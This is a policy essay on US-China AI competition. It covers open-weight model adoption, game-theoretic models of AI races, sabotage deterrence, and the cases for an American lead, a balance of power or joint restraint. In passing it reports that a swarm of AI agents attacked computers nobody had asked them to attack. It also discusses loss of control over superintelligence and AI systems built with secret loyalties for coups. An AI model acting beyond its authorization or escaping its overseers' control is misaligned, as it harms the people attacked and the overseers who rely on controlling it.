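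The export packages also do little for a government that fears being cut off, since it would still rely on American companies for chips and services. American open-weight models address that fear more directly. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) urge Washington to support these models and encourage permissive licenses. Days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, GPT-OSS. The larger one and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super each got about 17 to 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for models of their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of the benchmark for its size.

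American open models have been weaker than Chinese ones, though. Lambert and Brand followed two public rankings, one based on people's votes and one on tests. On both, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. They add that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because users of open models tend to pick the best one.

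Kimi K3 also set off a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*). A US ban would not stop other countries from using them, and it would hurt some American companies, since Chinese models are gaining American users through low prices and efficiency (ABC News, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*).

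### Hedging in Singapore and India

Singapore uses open models from both China and the United States. In late 2025 its national AI program, AI Singapore, released a version of SEA-LION, its Southeast Asian language model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. It also publishes a version built on Google's Gemma. If either company stopped releasing new models, Singapore could continue with the other's. But it still depends on the United States for advanced chips.

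India is warier of China. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, and in early 2025 its finance ministry told employees not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. Yet at about the same time, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. The government was then gathering more than 18,000 AI chips, most of them from Nvidia, for Indian developers to use. India could therefore run a Chinese model on American chips while keeping its data in the country.

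### What adoption reveals about American influence

Neither Singapore nor India has aligned itself with China, though both would count as users of Chinese AI in the adoption figures. Those figures measure choices among suppliers, and one supplier can gain without another losing. Visits to American chatbots kept growing during DeepSeek's surge in early 2025. A Chinese model can also make an American company more competitive, as when Harvey builds a product on Kimi K3.

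Better evidence of lost influence would be an American company or official offering foreigners more because they could turn to China. OpenAI's release of open weights is a plausible example, given what Altman said after R1. The evidence about the American government is mixed. Its export program shows that it wants to compete for customers, but in June 2026 it was still willing to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Good Chinese models were available by then, but none could match those.

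## Game-theoretic models of an AI race between rival states

A Chinese developer some months behind the frontier gives customers another supplier, but it may also make American developers less careful. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In an early and influential model, a close rival raises the danger of an AI disaster. In later models, the effect depends on how much luck matters, what each side knows, and whether a country that falls behind waits or gambles.

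### Why a close rival can make a leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

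A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Winning would then be worth about s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

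$$s - d \le s(1-e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{d}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

| Leader's safety level | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
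| No lead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent at full enmity, 60 percent at half that enmity, and zero at an enmity of 0.2. Halving the lead to 0.1 raises the danger in all three cases. In an exact tie, both teams abandon all precautions even if they dislike each other only slightly.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. If enmity is complete and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

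More information about capabilities can also raise the risk. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, there is no risk if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is also weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader skimps on safety if its rival is close. With lower enmity, public capabilities can be safer than private ones. At an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both are public.

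### Luck and secrecy

The assumption that the higher score always wins is a strong one, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but gave the weaker state a chance. Their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead in score matters:

$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m \times \text{lead in score})}$$

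A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20.

This changes the result for ties. Suppose two equally capable states have chosen the same safety level, s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, it loses ε/2, because it wins half the time and its AI is now ε less safe. In return, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The two effects cancel out when s = 2/(me), so both states choose that level, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, this gives a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10, 0.44 if m is 5, and full safety if m is 2. A tie therefore makes disaster certain only when luck plays no part.

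Luck also affects whether openness helps. In one worked example, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles to its own 40. Openness sped up the space race, because the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it had a close rival.

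They also considered races in which the loser's experiments, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because caution slows a state just as much but does less to protect it. This version is probably closer to AI, since the country that is behind could also build a dangerous system.

### Followers that wait and followers that gamble

In these models each side chooses once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the other side a chance to win.

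If hostility is moderate, or the follower is too weak to win by cutting corners, the follower waits. The danger then rises if it catches up, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. But if hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it does not yet understand. In that case the danger falls if it catches up, because it can achieve the same performance more safely. A hostile China a short distance behind could therefore be more dangerous than one that had drawn level.

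Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at once if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 percent. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, the follower waits, and above that the leader waits too. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each attempt safer but raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would deploy instead of waiting. Lower enmity never increased the danger.

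A leader might also offer the follower a deal to keep it from gambling. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares some technical knowledge and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy while checking that they do not build weapons. When the rewards of being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is intermediate.

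### Whether both sides can hold back

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when an AI race takes this form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

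Two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared risks such as war, misuse or loss of control over the AI.

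A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain is greater than the shared loss:

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would have had at a normal pace. If c is 40, neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to do so. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race, which would leave each with 20. Game theorists call this second case a coordination game.

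The result depends heavily on the assumption that one country's acceleration causes the entire shared loss. Once China accelerates, the United States gains no safety by holding back, so it should always accelerate too. If a second accelerating country added to the danger, it could make sense for the United States to hold back even when China does not. The model also cannot show what happens as China catches up, because the two countries start out equal.

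In a version with many rounds, AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and until then both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off. With c at 10, accelerating alone is worth 14 if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent, a country that earns at least 1.6 more per round by going slowly has no reason to accelerate. At 50 percent, it would need to earn 14 more. Going slowly may rarely earn more, since faster development usually brings in more money. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. This threat works if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any given round, mutual caution has a higher payoff than mutual acceleration, and each side can detect cheating.

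Some later work is more hopeful about restraint. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

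### Decisive advantage and the "Manhattan Trap"

The prize is usually thought to be enormous because the first country with superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for this. Military capability has to leap ahead very quickly, because a gradual rise would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. Superintelligence must also be able to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Otherwise a losing country could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

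They argue that anyone who believes this will happen should be afraid of racing, though they do not argue that it will. They give three reasons. First, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Second, a leap that fast would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Third, if the makers kept control, whoever ran the project would have as large an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign countries, which could end democracy in the country that won.

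Keeping the American project's research secret does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the research. If it can, the United States gains little by racing. Katzke and Futerman allow that China might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but the two sides would then be so close that neither could spare time for safety.

They conclude that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended order clear.) If a country thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Cooperation is better when

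$$10q > 1 + q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{9}$$

A country would need to be only 11 percent confident that its rival would comply, so an agreement could hold even with poor monitoring. But the payoffs are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need 50 percent confidence.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government concerned only with its own survival should build superintelligence. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent. An agreement therefore depends on what each government believes about the other's plans and whether it can verify them.

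### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that cannot trust its rival to hold back might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that the great powers could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say this situation may soon exist, because states can already attack AI projects by means such as hacking. They deny that they are calling for attacks. If the threat worked, a weaker country could restrain a stronger one without matching its AI.

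Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some promise in mutual deterrence, since it would slow AI development on both sides instead of accelerating it as a race would. But they think it would probably delay the most advanced systems rather than stop progress permanently. They also warn that it could lead to war, because if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack, and relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable.

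Nuclear deterrence also had the advantage over MAIM that a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Outsiders can't easily judge a project's progress toward superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. A leader in the race that expected sabotage might also hide its work or hurry to finish.

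There is little evidence on how governments would behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military force. Players do not have to live with the consequences, so real leaders may be more cautious. But a state that has fallen behind may understandably prefer a limited attack now if it expects to be defenseless after its rival succeeds.

### Whether a follower could check a self-improving leader

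A lag of several months could matter much more if the leader's AI began to improve itself. Suppose China is seven months behind and AI research becomes ten times as fast once a country's models reach a certain level. The United States would reach that level first and make 70 months' worth of ordinary progress before China got there. China would still be seven months behind by the calendar, but its models would be almost six years of ordinary progress behind. If research kept accelerating, the gap would continue to widen.

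William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if countries keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. Skeptics reply that new inventions still have to be procured and produced. An AI might design a better missile defense in a week, but factories would need much longer to build it.

China would therefore have to rely mostly on means other than its own AI. It could try to steal the leading model, which would quickly narrow the gap if it succeeded. It could also disrupt American data centers or withhold rare earths, though neither would help much if China acted too late. Its strongest check on the United States would be its nuclear weapons, as long as enough of them could survive an attack. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build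 a missile defense that stops every warhead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them.

If Fearon is right, a follower could deter an attack on itself even when its AI was years behind, as Waltz thought China could with a handful of missiles in 2000. It would be much less able to stop the leader from dominating markets, hacking its computers or coercing a third country, because a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe in such cases. If he is wrong, the follower can act only before the leader's advantage is complete. Even an unfounded fear of that advantage could make the follower quick to attack in a crisis.

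Countries can also prepare to withstand a rival's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends such preparations for the United States, including ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. The same preparations would make sense for China and would be less provocative than sabotage because they do not require an attack.

### What the models leave out

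Most of these models treat the United States and China as single decision-makers, but companies build most frontier AI. A leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company, which could make China's position less important. In a version of *Racing to the Precipice* where enmity differs between rivals, suppose an American follower is 0.05 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.1, and a Chinese follower is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without the American company overtaking it, but only 0.2 without the Chinese company doing so. China would then be the reason for the leader's low safety level, despite being further behind. But if the American company's enmity were 0.5, the leader would be limited to a safety level of 0.1 even without China.

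The models also leave out domestic politics. A government may race to please investors or voters, and a minor accident could turn the public against AI. Abraham and colleagues say they leave out such a backlash, along with the advantages of coming second and the difference between inventing AI and putting it to use. Espionage could quickly erase a large lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

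Disagreement about the risk can prevent cooperation that the models would otherwise predict, because one optimistic government is enough to start a race. In the example above, the gain from accelerating alone was 24. If Washington estimates the shared loss at 40 but Beijing estimates it at 10, Beijing accelerates whatever Washington does, and Washington's best response is to accelerate as well. Determining whether Beijing wants a race at all requires evidence from outside the models.

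The percentages in these models follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to measure American enmity toward China on a scale from 0 to 1, and there have been no races to superintelligence from which to estimate how often they end in disaster. Historical analogies help a little, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate the model, and one of their examples partly contradicts it. American physicists built the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would get it first, and some had worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered, but it was still at war with Japan and so had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to a rival's bomb.

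*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out what happens after someone wins, which is its most important omission for the idea of China as a counterweight. The contest ends with the first powerful AI, so there is no outcome in which two countries with advanced AI limit what each can do with it. In the model, a close rival can therefore make the leader less careful during the race but cannot restrain it afterward. A model that gave some value to such restraint could show that a closer rival raises the risk of an accident while lowering the risk that one country dominates the rest.

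## Arguments for American lead, a balance of AI power, or joint restraint

Some people want the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI, some want AI power divided so that no state holds it alone, and others want Washington and Beijing to restrain AI development jointly. They differ over whether to worry more about an AI accident or about one country dominating the rest. They also disagree about how strong and trustworthy the two countries are, and whether a small lead in AI can become permanent.

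### The case for an American or allied lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should lead together. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work could arrive within a few years and would then speed up its own development.
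2. The leading country could turn even a small lead at that point into overwhelming military power.
3. China is capable of getting there first.
4. An authoritarian government with so much power could make its rule permanent and impose its will abroad, which democracies are less likely to do.
5. A country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to make its AI safe, while a country in a close race cannot.
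6. The United States and its allies should therefore stay well ahead.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a deal. The United States would leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

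In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

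By September, Amodei had decided that AI was advancing too fast even for the leader. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also asked Washington to withhold chips from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On December 6, he said that the United States should pause AI development only if China did too. He called the chance of that "very low" but said "we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*).

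This position depends on China being strong enough to overtake the United States but reliant enough on foreign chips for Washington to hold it back. The measurements fit both descriptions, but they also imply a limit on how much safety a lead can provide. If Chinese models are seven months behind, their average lag as of January 2026, and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, China would catch up in 14 months. By then, American AI would be seven months behind its usual schedule. A seven-month lead therefore allows at most seven months of delay, however gradual the slowdown. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The United States could delay that long without falling behind only if China also slowed considerably, whether because of chip controls, because Chinese companies had fewer new American models to learn from, or by agreement.

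### Objections to seeking a lead

Critics doubt that a small lead in AI would mean domination. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy, minerals and alliances. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a country at capability level 30, which might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large gap would also be hard to keep, because rivals can steal models. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would stop a determined major state.

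Supporters of a lead can reply that self-improving AI would widen a small gap before the follower could close it. But the faster AI improves itself, the harder it may be to control. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to stay in control of AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers build and test their systems. That is a good reason to want careful developers in the lead, provided they can stay careful while keeping it.

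Some people think faster AI development helps safety because researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones and can use them to assist with the research. *Against racing to AGI* replies that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. Tests for dangerous behavior also do little good if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails them. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that they could learn a great deal from current models. If he is right, the need for capable models was a reason to build the current ones but is now a weak reason to rush to build more advanced ones.

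Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is dangerous because governments may misjudge one another, so a faster arrival could be more stable. This supports an American lead only indirectly, since it would favor a short transition whichever country came first. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that haste is already leading developers to cut corners.

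Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to accept because it would know it could not win. But a government about to become defenseless has little reason to trust a promise of noninterference, since nobody could make the United States keep it. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

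Leavy (2026) objects from the opposite side, arguing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's proposed slowdown would help Beijing. Amodei would address this by combining the slowdown with tighter chip controls, but that makes Chinese cooperation harder to get. According to Stan, Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script.

### The case for a balance of AI power

People who want a balance worry about what any government, including the American one, would do with such power if nobody could resist it. Their argument combines a fear about domestic politics with one about international politics:

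1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI could replace many of them.
2. A small group that controlled the most powerful AI could therefore seize power, even in a democracy.
3. A state without a rival could use such AI to dictate to other countries.
4. Smaller countries get better terms when they can turn to a second supplier.
5. No state should therefore hold such power alone.

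Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways the second premise could come true. Leaders could build AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves. Amodei shares much of this fear, warning that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and that companies could become powerful enough to capture the state. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues respond that an American monopoly could do the same for a dictator in Washington.

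Supporters of an American lead reply that democracies can strengthen their own checks on power. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons at home and giving courts or a legal panel an off switch for such weapons elsewhere. He also wants people facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the government's. These measures may be inadequate, but they address a domestic seizure of power more directly than a strong China would. Chinese AI could limit what an American dictator did to other countries, but it would do little to protect Americans. A tense rivalry might even give a would-be dictator an excuse for secrecy and emergency powers. China also has fewer domestic checks than the United States, so a balance between the two could leave the world with two AI-powered dictatorships.

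In *Alternative reality*, a column in the state-run China Daily, Powell (2025) argues that Washington wants control of chips, algorithms and platforms so that it can decide who uses which technology. He also argues that this control makes American sanctions possible, and that the release of DeepSeek's models shows other countries now have "real options". His comparison is uneven because it sets American practice against Chinese promises to respect national sovereignty. China could also exploit other countries' dependence on it, as its use of rare earths shows.

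Supporters of a balance of AI power can accept that China acts out of self-interest, because competition between two selfish suppliers still helps smaller countries. Their argument does require Chinese AI to be good enough to use.

Countries other than China could also act as a counterweight to American power. In *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, Wong (2025) criticizes reducing AI to a contest between two countries. Malaysia handles 13 percent of the world's chip packaging, assembly and testing, and the European Union's regulations influence companies far beyond its borders. Wong expects a world that no single power can dominate. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* suggests that France, Britain and the European Union could form an open coalition and announce in advance which AI developments they would try to deter. These countries can obstruct or regulate the leaders,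 but none is close to matching American AI, so for now they are a weaker check than China would be.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that a balance could not last. If the winner of a race to AGI takes everything, each side will keep trying to break the balance, and building more chips and bigger models only hastens its collapse. The best reply is to deny that the winner takes everything. A country a few months behind can remain a counterweight if domination requires a much larger lead, but if a few months are enough, any balance between the United States and China is temporary. Supporters of balance therefore have to reject the second premise of the case for a lead, or explain how the two sides could stay level during very rapid progress.

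### The case for joint restraint

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in October 2026 that a race would be dangerous for both powers. Their case has five steps:

1. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States.
2. A race would make war more likely.
3. It would also make it more likely that people lose control of AI, which would be a disaster for the winner as well.
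4. China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but an American race could push it into one.
5. The United States should therefore work on safety, both alone and with China, and avoid provoking a race.

The second step rests on several mechanisms. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear power falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Hidden cyberattacks could lead a government to fight without knowing its enemy had already compromised its forces. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

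To support the third step, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Such estimates are rough, but the argument requires only that the risk be substantial and grow when developers hurry. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI could cause a catastrophe even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. The owners could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control of their institutions.

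The fourth step is the most vulnerable because it is a claim about Chinese intentions. If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint may only ensure that China wins. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country cannot realistically be certain its rival will race regardless, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. It takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain.

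Illustrative payoffs show how a country's best choice can depend on its rival's. At first, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. *Against racing to AGI* lowers the payoff of a mutual race to 1, because of the added dangers, and that of racing alone to 3, because domination is uncertain. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, racing still beats holding back by 1 to 0. Like the paper, Amodei makes American restraint depend on what China is likely to do, but he is much more pessimistic about whether China would hold back.

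### Proposals for restraint and the power they assume

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization, proposed a global convention. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when a panel of experts judged that AI was about to start improving very rapidly. During that month, governments would draft treaties on matters such as limits on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models.

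MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, so the partnership would not be equal. He thinks Washington could accept a month-long pause if it led by well over a month, and a seven-month lead would shrink by only a seventh. He answers the objection that a leader would rather press ahead by arguing that the pause would reduce the risk of theft, supply cut-offs and attack. He also wants the pause to come early enough that such threats "still have force". His plan therefore relies on China as a counterweight, because its ability to steal, withhold supplies or retaliate gives Washington a reason to negotiate.

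Another objection is that the treaties would become worthless once AI had made the United States far stronger than everyone else. MacAskill replies that it might keep its promises anyway, or that the treaties could move further development into an international project. The second answer is stronger, because such a project would give other countries some control over the AI itself. He concedes that the plan would fail if AI took off within days or the American lead were too short.

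The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and points to calls for an international agreement to prohibit it. If that is right, the balance of power matters very little to the case for stopping, because an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one. Power would still matter for enforcement, since the United States and China would have to hold each other to the agreement and stop other countries from breaking it.

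Any agreement to restrain AI development has to deal with cheating. RAND's model of a race suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration. Inspectors could watch large data centers, but Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. *Against racing to AGI* mentions severe economic sanctions as a possible punishment but says there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 showed that sanctions can hurt the United States too, so a treaty between the two countries would not have to rely on American enforcement alone.

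Cooperation on safety research is easier because neither side has to stop developing AI. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this cooperation to the United States telling the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker when the same research also makes AI more useful, because sharing it could help the recipient catch up faster.

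### Whether a counterweight calls for faster Chinese AI

Someone can be glad that China restrains the United States without wanting China to speed up its AI program. They would have reason to want that only if they believed that the restraint depends on AI and that Chinese AI is too weak at its present pace. But China's strongest leverage in 2025 came from rare earths, and its nuclear weapons already deter an attack. Chinese AI is also probably good enough already for many commercial customers.

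The case for a faster Chinese program rests on two further premises. The first is that the United States won't respond by speeding up as well, which would leave the gap the same while both countries took more risks. The second is that the benefit of restraining Washington outweighs the added risk of an accident and the risk that China becomes the dominant power itself. Someone who rejects any of the four premises can value the counterweight and still oppose a faster Chinese program. They might prefer a slower American one, which would also narrow the gap.

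Supporters of a counterweight have a reason to be wary of some kinds of joint restraint. If both countries stopped advancing AI today, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar inequality. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and offered the others help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for forgoing them. China could reasonably ask for something comparable, such as access to chips for civilian uses.

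### Whether distrust of China calls for racing

Distrust of the Chinese government does not by itself justify racing either. The inference needs at least these additional premises:

- China will race even if the United States holds back.
- Racing will keep the United States ahead, and China will not steal the results or attack.
- The lead will be large enough to prevent what Americans fear China would do.
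- Americans will keep control of the AI, and their own government will not abuse it.
- No safer policy, such as chip controls, deterrence or an agreement with inspections, would work as well.

Amodei distrusts Beijing and wants to deny it chips, but he also wants American companies to slow down. Someone who thinks Chinese developers are careless has another reason to share safety techniques with them, because an accident in China could harm Americans too. Distrust is also a reason to insist on inspections, as the United States did in its 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles.

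Even if all five premises are true, they show only that racing is in America's interest. A Brazilian or an Indian would need a further reason to support it, namely that the world would be better off with the United States ahead. People who distrust both Washington and Beijing will probably reject that claim and may want restraint from both without wanting either to win.

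## Studies of the race narrative and of China's own aims

The case for racing is much stronger if China is already racing, or would race whatever the United States did. Many American officials and executives assume this. Their view is often called the race narrative, the public claim that the United States and China are in a contest for AI supremacy that one of them will win. Researchers have studied who makes this claim and for what purpose, and whether Chinese documents support it. Most conclude that China is competing hard in AI but has not started a national race to superintelligence, though some of the evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret.

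### Who says there is a race

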